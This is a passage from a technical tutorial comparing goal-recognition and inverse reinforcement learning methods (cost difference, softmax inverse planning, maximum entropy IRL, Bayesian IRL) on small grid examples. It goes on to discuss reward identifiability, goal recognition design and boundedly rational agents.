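where each Z adds up exp(total reward) over all the paths between the two places. The ratio is high if the destination is much easier to reach from B than it was from A. If a single best path dominates each sum, this gives the same ranking as Masters and Sardina's rule for the airport traveller, which compares how much closer she has come to each gate. The difference is that the distances now reflect what taxi drivers actually prefer.

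IRL works poorly when demonstrations have different goals and the observer doesn't know it. Zhu and colleagues point out that an animal in an experiment may pursue one subgoal after another, so its actions contradict each other if a single reward function has to explain them all. Their program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They avoid this by dividing the record into segments and finding a separate reward function for each. In their test, a "snake" on a 48-by-48 grid chases a reward that jumps to a new square whenever the snake reaches it, and the researchers told the program when each jump happened. With a real animal, someone would first have to work out when its goal changed.

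## One short walk scored by every method

An agent stands at (0,0) on a grid without edges. It can move up, down, left or right. Each move costs 1 and always succeeds. The observer considers three goals two rows above the agent, L at (−1,2), M at (0,2) and R at (1,2), and initially treats them as equally probable. The agent moves up, then left, then right, and the observer sees every move. The layout and the first move follow the example that Ramírez and Geffner used to explain their cost difference. The other two moves show disagreements between the methods that a single step can't.

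The observer records each move together with the cell it started from, such as "up from (0,0)". All three goals are higher than the start, so every plan for every goal contains an "up" move. If the observer recorded only "up", every plan would comply with the first observation, and the first move would carry no information.

Almost everything a planner contributes to this example fits in one small table.

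| Cheapest plan that | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaches the goal from (0,0) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| begins with up | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| begins with up, left | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| begins with up, left, right | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The next table gives the results of three methods with β = 1. Each set of probabilities is in the order L, M, R.

| Moves seen | Optimal goal set | Cost difference | Softmax, step by step |
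|---|---|---|---|
| Up | L, M, R | 0.27, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.45, 0.28 |
| Up, left | L | 0.68, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Up, left, right | none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.19 |

### Where the numbers part company

The costs determine the optimal goal set. Moving up adds nothing to the cost of any goal, so all three stay. Moving left adds 2 to the cost of M and R, which leaves only L. Moving right takes the agent back to a cell it has already visited, so it has wasted two steps whichever goal it has, and the set is empty. Ramírez and Geffner call filtering goals without weighting them a critical aspect of their 2009 model. After the third move, the filter therefore can't distinguish between the three goals, even though the observer has a complete record of the walk.

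Calculating the cost difference also requires the lowest-cost plan that doesn't comply. After the first move, the differences are 0, −2 and 0, as in the original example, and M leads. After the second move they are 0, 2 and 2. After the third they are 2, 2 and 2, so the three goals are tied, as they were at the start.

To use the softmax method, the observer needs the probability of each move under each goal, and only two cases arise on this grid. If the goal is straight ahead, one move is good and three are bad. With β = 1, the good move has a probability of 0.71 and each bad one 0.10. If the goal lies diagonally, two moves are good and two are bad, and at the same β each good move has a probability of 0.44 and each bad one 0.06.

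| Goal | Up from (0,0) | Left from (0,1) | Right from (−1,1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| M | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.030 |
| R | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.012 |

After one move the two methods nearly agree. They differ slightly because the cost difference compares only the best plan that complies with the observed move and the best plan that doesn't, as if the agent had two options. For M, this gives going up a probability of 0.88. The softmax rule counts each of the three bad moves separately, which raises their combined probability and lowers the probability of going up to 0.71.

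After the second move, the cost difference scores M and R the same, because an agent bound for either has wasted two steps. The softmax rule, however, makes M 2.6 times as probable as R. Part of that gap is reasonable, because an agent bound for R might well have started by going right, so the first move up is weaker evidence for R than for M. The rest is harder to defend, because going left was a mistake for both goals, yet the rule gives it a probability of 0.10 under M and 0.06 under R. This happens because an agent bound for R had two good moves at that point, which left less probability for mistakes.

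The third move makes this oddity easier to see. L and R are mirror images from both the start and the agent's current cell. An agent bound for L would have made one mistake by moving right, and an agent bound for R would have made one by moving left. The softmax rule still gives L 0.31 and R 0.19. The L-bound agent made its mistake directly below its goal, where only one move was good, while the R-bound agent made its mistake where two moves were good. So L scores higher because of the number of good alternatives, not because of how much movement either agent wasted.

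(These figures value a move by the cheapest route that starts with it. Baker and colleagues also count the cost of the agent's own later mistakes, so their model would give somewhat different probabilities at β = 1.)

### Why the step losses add up to the excess cost

The softmax method never compares whole plans, and the optimal goal set is nothing but a comparison of whole plans. They are nevertheless closely related. Define the loss of a move, for a given goal, as

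loss = cost of the move + distance to the goal afterwards − distance to the goal before

A good move has a loss of 0, because it costs 1 and brings the agent 1 closer. A bad move has a loss of 2. Subtracting the same number from the cost of every available move doesn't change softmax probabilities, so the rule becomes

P(move | goal) = exp(−β × loss) / sum of exp(−β × loss) over all available moves

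Now multiply the probabilities along the walk. The numerators multiply to exp(−β × total loss). In the total, each intermediate distance appears twice, once as the distance after a move and once, with a minus sign, as the distance before the next. These cancel, and only the two ends remain:

total loss = cost of the walk so far + distance to the goal now − distance to the goal at the start

The sum telescopes to the excess cost, which is how much more the cheapest plan costs if it begins with the observed steps. For M after three moves, the excess cost is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

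The denominators remain. As β grows, the terms for bad moves vanish and each good move contributes 1, so each denominator approaches the number of equally good moves at that point. Taking logarithms gives

log P(walk | goal) ≈ −β × excess cost − sum over steps of log(number of best moves)

Only the first term grows with β, so when β is high enough, any difference in excess cost outweighs everything else, including the priors, as long as no prior is zero. The goals with the smallest excess cost then get nearly all the probability. If that smallest excess cost is zero, these goals are exactly the optimal goal set. Inverse planning with a very reliable agent therefore selects the same goals as the 2009 filter wherever the filter gives an answer, and selects the least wasteful goals where it doesn't.

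On this walk the fallback applies after the third move. All three goals have an excess cost of 2, so none drops out and the tie term decides the whole result:

| Goal | Best moves at (0,0) | At (0,1) | At (−1,1) | Product | Posterior for very high β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2/7 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4/7 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1/7 |

The posterior is proportional to one over the product, which gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14, not far from the 0.31, 0.50 and 0.19 at β = 1. Counting the agent's later mistakes, as Baker and colleagues do, doesn't change the limit, because the expected cost of those mistakes shrinks exponentially as β grows.

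The cost difference keeps the same goals in the limit, because it equals the excess cost for every inconsistent goal and is zero or negative for every consistent one. But the formula has no such tie term, so after the third move it gives each goal a probability of one third for any β.

The telescoped form also explains Masters and Sardina's shortcut for maps, which uses only the distance to the goal now minus the distance at the start. The shortcut leaves out the length of the walk so far, which is the same for every goal, so the ranking doesn't change. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) reports practically no loss of accuracy.

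However, putting this shorter difference into the 2010 formula changes the probabilities. After the second move, the difference is −2 for L and 0 for the other goals, so L gets 0.47 instead of 0.68. A constant added to every goal's cost would cancel in a plain exponential, but it doesn't cancel here because the formula has the form 1 / (1 + exp(β × difference)). This matters to an observer who acts only when the probability passes a threshold such as 0.6, but not to one who only wants the top-ranked goal.

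### Adding up all the plans, or taking the best

Where Ramírez and Geffner keep only the best plan that complies, maximum entropy IRL adds up all of them. Written with costs, its formula for predicting a driver's destination gives the walk a likelihood of

P(walk | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the walk) × Z(present cell to goal) / Z(start to goal)

where Z(x to goal) is the sum of exp(−β × cost) over every path from x that ends on first reaching the goal.

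At β = 1 this calculation fails on our grid because Z is infinite. There are 4ⁿ walks of n moves, each with weight exp(−n), so their total weight is (4/e)ⁿ, or about 1.47ⁿ, which grows with n. Only some of these walks reach the goal for the first time on their last move, but their share falls too slowly to stop the growth. An agent choosing among whole paths in these proportions would mostly pick enormously long ones, because there are so many. The best-plan approximation avoids this problem because it leaves out the long paths.

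Ziebart and colleagues warn that when the agent can stop at its destination at no cost, the sum can diverge even if every step has a cost. They add that weights learned from journeys that end must give a finite sum. In their taxi study, they restricted the sum to a smaller class of reasonably good paths, which limited the cycles and saved computing time. On our grid, any β above ln 4, about 1.39, makes the sum finite. The next table uses β = 2.

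| Moves seen | Cost difference | Softmax, step by step | Maximum entropy over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.49, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.42, 0.29 |
| Up, left | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Up, left, right | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.29, 0.56, 0.15 | 0.29, 0.42, 0.29 |

After the second move, the cost difference favours L over M by about 28 to 1, but the full sum does so by only about 8 to 1, for two reasons. L has three shortest routes from the start, and only one begins with up and left, so the full sum gives the walk a likelihood of 0.28 under L, where the best-plan formula gives 0.5. M has a single shortest route from the start, but an agent that has strayed to (−1,1) has two equally short ways to finish. The full sum counts both, which roughly doubles the walk's likelihood under M.

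The third row matches the first in the last column because the formula depends on the goal only through the agent's starting cell and present cell, and after three moves the agent is back where it was after one. The two extra steps add the same amount for every goal, so they cancel. L and R are therefore equal again, as the symmetry of the grid suggests they should be.

The maximum entropy model can also generate the walk one move at a time, with

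P(move) = exp(−β × cost of the move) × Z(next cell to goal) / Z(this cell to goal)

When we multiply these along the walk, every intermediate Z cancels, whereas the softmax rule left a tie term at every step. This is because Z counts all the routes that follow a move, while the ordinary softmax rule uses only the best one. As a result, the ordinary rule gives too little probability to paths through places with many branches and too much to paths through places with few. Ziebart and colleagues call this distortion "label bias", a name from research on labelling sequences. It affects R on our walk. The causal version of maximum entropy IRL that Gleave and Toyer explain would give the same figures as the version used here, since it differs only when actions have uncertain outcomes.

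When β is very high, the full sum keeps the same goals as the other methods but weights them by counting shortest routes. After the third move, it gives 2/7 to L, 3/7 to M and 2/7 to R.

### When the methods agree

These methods will all keep the same goals only if they are given the same candidates, starting point and costs, actions are deterministic, β is high, and the agent pursues one goal throughout. For the probabilities to match as well, there must also be a single shortest route to each goal from every cell. The tie terms would then vanish, the best plan would dominate the sum, and the three likelihoods would approach one another as β grew. Open grids have a great many ties, while road networks have few because two routes rarely take exactly the same time.

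When the methods agree exactly at moderate β, it is usually by luck or because the example is very small. The corridor with two doors is a very small example, because the agent made a single choice between two options.

Multiplying step by step also requires a complete record. Ramírez and Geffner point out that Baker and colleagues' method assumes observations without gaps, and that it has to compute and store a value for every action in every state for every goal. Suppose the observer looks away at first and sees only the last move of our walk, right from (−1,1). The planner fills in the lowest-cost way of getting there, and the cost differences are 2, 2 and 2, as before. The softmax observer has no probability for a step it didn't see. It would have to add up the probabilities of every way the agent could have reached (−1,1), the kind of sum the best-plan formula was designed to avoid.

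### The same answer from Bayesian IRL

In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, the prior can cover any reward functions. Suppose the observer allows only three, one each for L, M and R. The function for L gives −1 for every move until the agent reaches L and 0 after that, and the other two do the same for M and R. Suppose also that the discount factor is 1, so later rewards count in full.

Q\*, the value that their softmax rule gives an action, is then minus the length of the shortest route that starts with that action. For L, it is −3 for moving up or left from (0,0) and −5 for moving right or down. The inverse planner used the same values, so the likelihoods are the same when α equals β. If the priors are also the same, so is every posterior in the softmax column. Ziebart and colleagues likewise treat Q\* for their taxi drivers as the cost of the best path to the destination after a given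 action.

So fixed-goal inverse planning, in the form used for this walk, is Bayesian IRL with a very narrow prior. The match also depends on the costs and the discounting. Many IRL examples instead reward the agent for arriving and discount the delay. If the agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and nothing for other moves, with a discount factor of 0.9 and α still at 1, the posterior after the first move is 0.33 for L, 0.34 for M and 0.33 for R, so the observer has learned almost nothing.

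A higher α would help, but no single value makes the two models match everywhere. When the agent is next to its goal, a two-step detour loses 0.19 of reward. When the goal is 30 steps away, the same detour loses only about 0.009, because the reward is already heavily discounted. Under the step-cost model, the detour loses 2 in both places. With discounting, the losses also don't add up to the excess cost, so an observer judges an early detour more leniently than a late one of the same length.

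### A separate reward for every cell

Without the restriction, every cell has its own reward, which the agent collects whenever it enters. The walk doesn't end at any particular cell. The observer again sees the moves up, left and right.

If (0,1) and (−1,1) each carry a reward of 1 and every other cell carries 0, the agent collects 1 on each of its three moves. No three-move walk on this grid could earn more. The moves that were wasteful for L, M and R are optimal for an agent that values these two cells and moves back and forth between them.

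Many other reward functions work just as well. The two cells can have any values, as long as no other cell is worth more than the lower of the two. Even if the two values differ, the agent can't improve on shuttling between the cells, because it has to move every turn and so can enter the better cell at most every second move. M could be worth zero or minus a thousand. This family of reward functions has as many free parameters as the grid has cells, and it includes a reward of zero everywhere.

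A Bayesian observer doesn't treat all of these alike, but the likelihood doesn't keep its inferences close to the original three goals. With a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 1, the walk has a probability of 0.14 under the two-cell reward, compared with 0.03 under M, the best of the three goals. Raising both rewards from 1 to 5 increases the probability to 0.95, because under the softmax rule an agent chooses the best moves more reliably when rewards are larger. Only a prior that makes such rewards improbable can stop the observer from favoring them. An agent with no preferences makes each move with a probability of one quarter, so the whole walk has a probability of 0.016, which is higher than under R.

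The choice of candidates also affects what the observer expects the agent, now at (0,1), to do next. An observer who averages over L, M and R by the softmax rule at β = 1 assigns a probability of 0.58 to moving up and 0.20 to moving left, while one who has settled on the two-cell reward of 5 assigns 0.98 to moving left.

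## What behaviour cannot settle

The observer who allowed every cell of the grid its own reward learned very little from three moves. Suppose it can instead watch for as long as it likes, sees the agent act many times in every state, and is right about how the agent turns rewards into actions. It will then know the agent's policy exactly but still not know the reward function, because quite different reward functions can explain the same policy perfectly. A softmax observer can reject a reward of zero everywhere once the agent shows any preference, but other reward functions will still fit equally well.

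### Two reward functions, one policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, came to this from the other direction. Programmers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a program while it learns, and they need to know that the extras won't change which behaviour is best. The safe way is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in potential:

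R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. This is potential shaping. To see why it is safe, add up the extra payments along a walk through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes, as the excess cost did, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If the walk can end, the potential must be zero in the states where it ends.) The agent is already in s₀ when it chooses, so the value of every option changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

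Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless one knows more about the MDP.

This example uses the same three rooms in a row and the same discount factor of 0.9. Under the "place reward", a turn earns 1 if it begins in C and 0 otherwise. The best discounted totals from A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10. Using these totals as the potentials gives a second reward function, the "route reward".

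| Move | Place reward | Route reward | Probability under either (softmax, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B to A | 0 | −1.71 | 0.11 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.90 | 0.26 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| C to B | 1 | −0.90 | 0.29 |
| Stay in C | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

An agent with the place reward is rewarded for being in C, while one with the route reward is only penalised for leaving a particular route. Most people would call these different motives, yet the two agents behave identically, including in their mistakes.

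Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with the original rewards and different initial value estimates. For a broad class of learners, the two are therefore indistinguishable by their behaviour throughout learning.

How many such alternatives are there? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for maximum-entropy behaviour. The observer can pick any total v(s) it likes for each state, and exactly one reward function produces both those totals and the observed policy π:

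R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

The ambiguity therefore has as many dimensions as there are states. The three rooms have seven moves between them, and so seven unknown rewards. The policy gives seven probabilities, but they add up to one in each room, so only four are independent. That leaves three numbers free, one per room.

Kang credits the same result partly to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite state and action spaces to very general ones, so the ambiguity isn't limited to small examples.

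### What each kind of behaviour hides

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify the reward changes that an observer cannot detect with any amount of data. Which changes are undetectable depends on how the agent behaves. The last column of the table draws on Skalse (2025), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

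| The agent's behaviour | Reward changes that leave no trace | What the observer can still do in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal (and it sometimes takes each of the best actions) | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Find an optimal policy |
| Softmax | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action | Rank all policies, good and bad |
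| Maximum causal entropy | The same as for softmax | The same as for softmax |

"Moving reward between outcomes" is possible only when an action has more than one possible outcome, as when an agent tries a sticky door that opens nine times in ten. A reward of 10 for getting through and 0 for getting stuck averages 9, the same as a reward of 9 in either case. The agent has to decide before it knows whether the door will open, so only the average affects its choice.

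It may seem odd that a perfect agent reveals less than one that makes mistakes. But a perfect agent shows only which action is best, while a softmax agent also shows by how much. If it stays in A 31% of the time, an observer who knows that β is 1 can work out that staying costs it 0.81. (An observer who doesn't know β has a further problem, which the next section takes up.)

An optimal agent's choices may not show how it ranks the options it rejects, which matters when its best option isn't available. Suppose the agent always goes to C. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 for A, B and C would explain this, and so would 0, 0.5 and 1. If C were closed, the agent would prefer A under the first set of rewards and B under the second. A softmax agent would sometimes go to A or B by mistake, and how often it went to each would show which it preferred.

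An observer with only trajectories also learns nothing about rewards that the agent can't reach. An optimal agent may leave some reachable states unvisited too. The rewards there can vary widely, but only up to a limit, because the agent would have visited a state with a large enough reward.

Asking people for comparisons can reveal more than watching them act. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares short stretches of behaviour, and errs more often when the stretches are close in value, unlimited comparisons determine every reward except those for impossible transitions. This result depends heavily on the person's errors following the assumed formula exactly.

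The ambiguity is therefore harmless to someone who only wants a good policy in the environment where the observer collected the data, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose somebody rebuilds the corridor so that the right-hand door of B leads to A and the left-hand door leads to C. An agent with the place reward would now use the left-hand door. If the observer has inferred the route reward and attached its penalties to the doors, it will expect the agent to keep using the right-hand door and shuttle between A and B for ever. If it has attached the penalties to the rooms that the doors lead to, it will predict correctly. The observer could not have learned which to choose from the agent's behaviour in the old corridor, because the right-hand door of B never led to A there.

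Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action has different outcomes in the new environment, the average reward the observer has inferred for it there could be any number. They note that the result relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the agent's present state faces less ambiguity.

### Putting a price on the ambiguity

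The classification is yes-or-no, so it can't distinguish a harmless remaining difference from a disastrous one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the loss instead. They define the loss for the intended use and take the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the data. They then choose the answer whose worst loss over that set is smallest.

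To apply this to the three rooms, suppose the agent is optimal, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the question is how much more the agent values a turn in A than a turn in B. The conditions from the section on IRL allow any difference from −1 to 0.9. The safest answer is the midpoint, −0.05, which could be off by up to 0.95. The demonstrations are almost useless for this question, although they are sufficient to find the best policy in the same building, with a worst-case loss of zero.

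Lazzati and Metelli complain that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the truth. In the example, such a method might pick rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1, return 0.9, and be wrong by 1.9 without any warning. The cautious approach at least reports how large the error could be. But it can't supply information that the record lacks, and guarding against the worst case is wasteful if that case is very unlikely.

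### Seeing the agent under other conditions

The observer could tell the place reward from the route reward by watching a less patient agent with the same tastes. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the reward in C gives little reason to leave A, so an agent with the place reward stays in A with probability 0.44, up from 0.31. An agent with the route reward still stays with probability 0.31, because its penalty for staying is immediate. About a hundred choices in A would usually be enough to distinguish the two rewards.

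Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in two environments with sufficiently different transitions, can identify the reward function up to an added constant. This is possible because the kind of shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged depends on the discount factor and the transitions. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the true reward cannot be identified only if shaping it with one potential under the first set of conditions and another under the second can give the same reward function. In the three rooms, any two different discount factors rule this out, except when the potentials are constant.

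The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two sets of conditions are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the inferred rewards. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, for instance, the probabilities of staying in A would be 0.308 and 0.312, and it would take tens of thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart. The observer also has to know both discount factors and be sure that the agent's tastes haven't changed between the two conditions, which is easier to arrange for a robot than for a person.

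If the reward depends only on the current state, one environment may be enough to identify it. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same place. When each action has a certain outcome, the reward is identifiable, again up to a constant, if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. The three rooms meet this condition because the agent can reach all of them in one step from B.

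Behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward on a grid where the agent has to move every turn. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, the agent alternates between black and white whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting 10 from that of every white cell doesn't affect its choices, because each bonus of 9 is cancelled by a discounted penalty of 0.9 × 10 on the next move. An observer could therefore conclude that the agent prefers black cells when it is indifferent to colour.

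An observer who can choose the agent's environments can narrow down its reward function much further. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for choosing them, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The paper treats the ambiguity that no environment could remove as superficial and concentrates on the part that better experiments can remove.

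More environments aren't automatically better, though. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a pair of MDPs in which a learner taught only in the first recovers a reward that works in both, but one taught only in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. The learner needs trajectories that differ in all the respects that the reward depends on.

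An observer doesn't always need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently varied environments, with linearly independent transition matrices, guarantee transfer even if they don't fully identify the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which deals with interacting agents, similarly seeks only a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one, but finds that a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for that.

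### Goals that share a beginning

An observer with a list of possible goals faces a different kind of ambiguity, which is usually temporary. Suppose an agent enters a hall at (0,0) and takes a shortest route, three steps long, to either gate L at (−1,2) or gate R at (1,2). If it goes left first, its goal is L. But it can also go up twice before turning, and until it turns the observer can't tell which gate it wants.

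In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) define the worst-case distinctiveness of an environment as the largest number of steps that can begin an optimal plan for two different goals. Here it is 2. Despite the name, a high value is bad, because an agent can hide its goal for longer.

The measure doesn't depend on what any particular agent does, so a designer can calculate it in advance and then alter the building. In the hall, a single barrier directly above the entrance forces the agent to go left or right at once, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. Each gate is still three steps away. Keren and colleagues use a larger airport map of the same kind, where a single barrier reduces the value from 4 to 0.

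Adding a third gate, M, at (0,2) leaves the worst-case distinctiveness of the open hall at 2, because "up, up" leads to M and is also the start of a route to L or R. The barrier above the entrance would work as before, but it would lengthen the shortest route to M from two steps to four, and Keren and colleagues don't allow changes that lengthen the shortest route to any goal. The designer instead has to block the sideways moves out of (0,1) and (0,2), which takes four barriers. The first step then has to be left for L and right for R.

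To find the value for two goals, their program plans jointly for two imaginary agents, one for each goal. The agents get a small discount on every step they take together, so the lowest-cost joint plan keeps them together for as long as possible, but the discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile. The point where they separate gives the value. With more goals, the program repeats this for every pair. On grid navigation problems it took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 20.3 seconds for a search through the shared routes.

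Redesign often can't help. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, the better of two search methods found an improvement in 47% of problems about moving keys around a grid, 21% of grid navigation problems, 14% of delivery problems and 9% of word-spelling problems. When it succeeded, it shortened the longest shared beginning by an average of about three and a half steps, but by only one step in the word-spelling problems.

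The measure concerns when an observer can be certain of the agent's goal, and the observer may have a good guess much earlier. It also assumes that the agent takes only optimal routes and that the observer sees every step. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extends the approach to agents that sometimes take suboptimal routes. Routes to different goals that share a long beginning remain a practical problem. *WoRD* (2026), which presents a method for recognising goals from noisy measurements while the agent is still moving, notes the same problem in its setting.

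### Certainty from a short list

Goal-based methods look less ambiguous than IRL. The agent in the hall reveals its goal within three steps, whereas no amount of observation in the three rooms can distinguish the place reward from the route reward. Goals can also be permanently ambiguous if two of them have the same plans. For example, "be in room K" and "have coffee" are indistinguishable as long as the only coffee machine is in K. A false belief can also look like a different desire, as it did when somebody moved the machine. But with a sensible list of destinations and an agent that knows its way around, the ambiguity normally ends when the agent arrives.

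Much of this advantage comes from the list, which rules out every other reward function before the agent moves. A Bayesian IRL observer with the same list gave the same answers on the grid. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that the standard definition of goal recognition assumes the list contains a goal that explains the observations. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) likewise assumes that exactly one goal on the list is correct.

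If that assumption is false, the observer can be confident and wrong. Suppose the agent wants something far to the left, at (−20,0), but the list contains only L, M and R. The agent walks left along the bottom row. Its first step is a good move for L and a mistake for the other two. Its second is a mistake for all three, though the softmax rule penalises L slightly less. From the third step on, each move is equally bad for all three goals, so the probabilities stop changing.

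With β = 1, the observer gives L a probability of 82% after two steps and the same probability after twenty, when the agent is 21 steps away from L. With β = 2, the figure is 97%. The cost-difference formula makes the same kind of error and settles at 79% for β = 1. Further observations can't correct the error because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another.

The optimal goal set contains only L after the first step and is empty after the second. An empty set can be a sign that a goal is missing, but it doesn't show that one is, because the set also became empty on the earlier walk of up, left and right, where the agent might have been careless.

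The observer can also find signs of a problem in the likelihoods before normalising them. After four steps to the left, the walk is 26 times as probable for an agent that moves at random as for one heading for L. The observer could add a fourth candidate, "none of these", and model it as random movement. If all four candidates are equally probable at the start, the probability of "none of these" reaches 96% after those four steps. The observer then knows that something is wrong with its assumptions, but not whether the agent has an unlisted goal or just makes more mistakes than β allows, and it does not know where the agent is going. *GRAIL* (2026), a goal recogniser that learns a policy for each goal by imitation, lists its closed set of goals as a limitation and says that handling unlisted goals would take extra tools, such as tools that detect novelty or discover new goals.

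Sometimes the list of possible goals is complete. An airport's gates are all known, and a passenger who has passed security is almost certainly going to one of them. In a private home, nobody could list everything a person might want, so a posterior of 97% means only that one listed goal fits much better than the others. Goal recognition is also easier than inferring rewards, because an observer who wants to know which gate a passenger will use doesn't need to know whether she enjoys being there or merely dislikes leaving the route.

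## When the observed agent does not act as the method assumes

The last section mostly assumed that the observer had a correct model of the agent's behaviour, and even then some questions about the agent could not be answered. In practice the model is also wrong to some degree. People turn the wrong way out of a lift, set off before planning the journey properly, or walk through the park out of habit. An observer who treats all of this as random noise will cope with the wrong turn but not with the poor planning or the habit.

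### One walker on three mornings

A woman lives on an open grid where each block costs 1 to walk. The shop is three blocks east and three north of her home, and the office is three blocks east and three south. The observer thinks the two destinations are equally likely and uses β = 1.

On Monday she wants to go to the shop, but absent-mindedly steps south, notices her mistake, and walks two blocks north. The step south removes the shop from the optimal goal set. Turning back removes the office too, leaving the set empty for the rest of her walk, as in the Noisy Walk. The methods that return probabilities recover quickly. The cost difference gives the shop a probability of 0.87 and the softmax rule gives it 0.88. After one more block north, both give it 0.98.

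On Tuesday she wants to get to the office, which is now behind two locked doors. She has a pass that opens one lock, once. A locked locker in the lobby holds two more passes, so she should use her pass there first. She doesn't think that far ahead, uses it on the outer door, and can't open the inner one. No plan that reaches the office begins this way, so the cost of complying with the observations is infinite and the probability of the office falls to zero. She can still reach the shop, so the observer concludes that she was going shopping. The softmax rule with step costs gives the same answer.

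On Wednesday she wants the office again and sets off east. A shortest route to either the office or the shop can start east, so every method ranks the two equally. But she likes the park to the north and goes through it on 19 of every 20 trips to the shop. An observer who knew this would give the office a probability of 0.91 after one block.

| Morning | What she does | Optimal goal set | Cost difference | Softmax, step by step |
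|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Wants the shop; goes south, north, north | Empty | Shop 0.87 | Shop 0.88 |
| Limited planning | Wants the office; uses her pass on the outer door | Empty | Shop 1 | Shop 1 |
| Habit | Wants the office; goes east | Shop and office | Office 0.5 | Office 0.5 |

The Wednesday habit doesn't lengthen her walk, and the observer only misses a clue. A habit that takes her out of her way can mislead the observer badly, because the softmax rule treats each mistake as independent of the others. Suppose she always starts with a step south to look at the river, even when she is going to the shop. One such step favours the office by about 7 to 1. If the observer sees only her first step on ten mornings and assumes that she has the same destination each time, the odds reach nearly 500 million to 1. More data cancels out random mistakes, but it makes the observer increasingly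 confident in the wrong destination when the mistakes come from a habit.

### An agent that plans a little at a time

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring an agent's goal even when the agent makes mistakes because its planning is limited. The method models an agent that plans for a while, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it reaches the end of the plan or an unexpected state.

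Each time it plans, the agent draws a random budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops. With the settings in the main tests the average is 38. It then searches outwards from where it is, and prefers states with a low estimated total cost:

P(examine state s next) ∝ exp(−(cost of reaching s + estimated distance from s to the goal) / γ)

Here γ sets how random the search is and is not the discount factor. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it picked. The estimated distance is crude, and in a maze it may be the number of rows and columns to the goal, ignoring walls and doors. A state just inside the outer door therefore looks promising, and an agent with a small budget may use its only pass to get there.

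The formula is exponential, like the softmax rule, but the randomness is in the planning rather than in each step. This matters when somebody walks six blocks the wrong way because she forgot that a bridge is closed. With β = 1, the softmax rule treats these as six separate mistakes, each about 7 times less probable than a good step, so all six together are about 160,000 times less probable than six good steps. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, one bad plan can account for all six.

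The observer can't add up every plan the agent might have made, so it uses a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of guesses and reweights them as evidence comes in. Each guess, or particle, consists of a goal and the plan the agent has supposedly made so far. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works like this:

1. Draw a set of goals from the prior, and start each particle with one goal and an empty plan.
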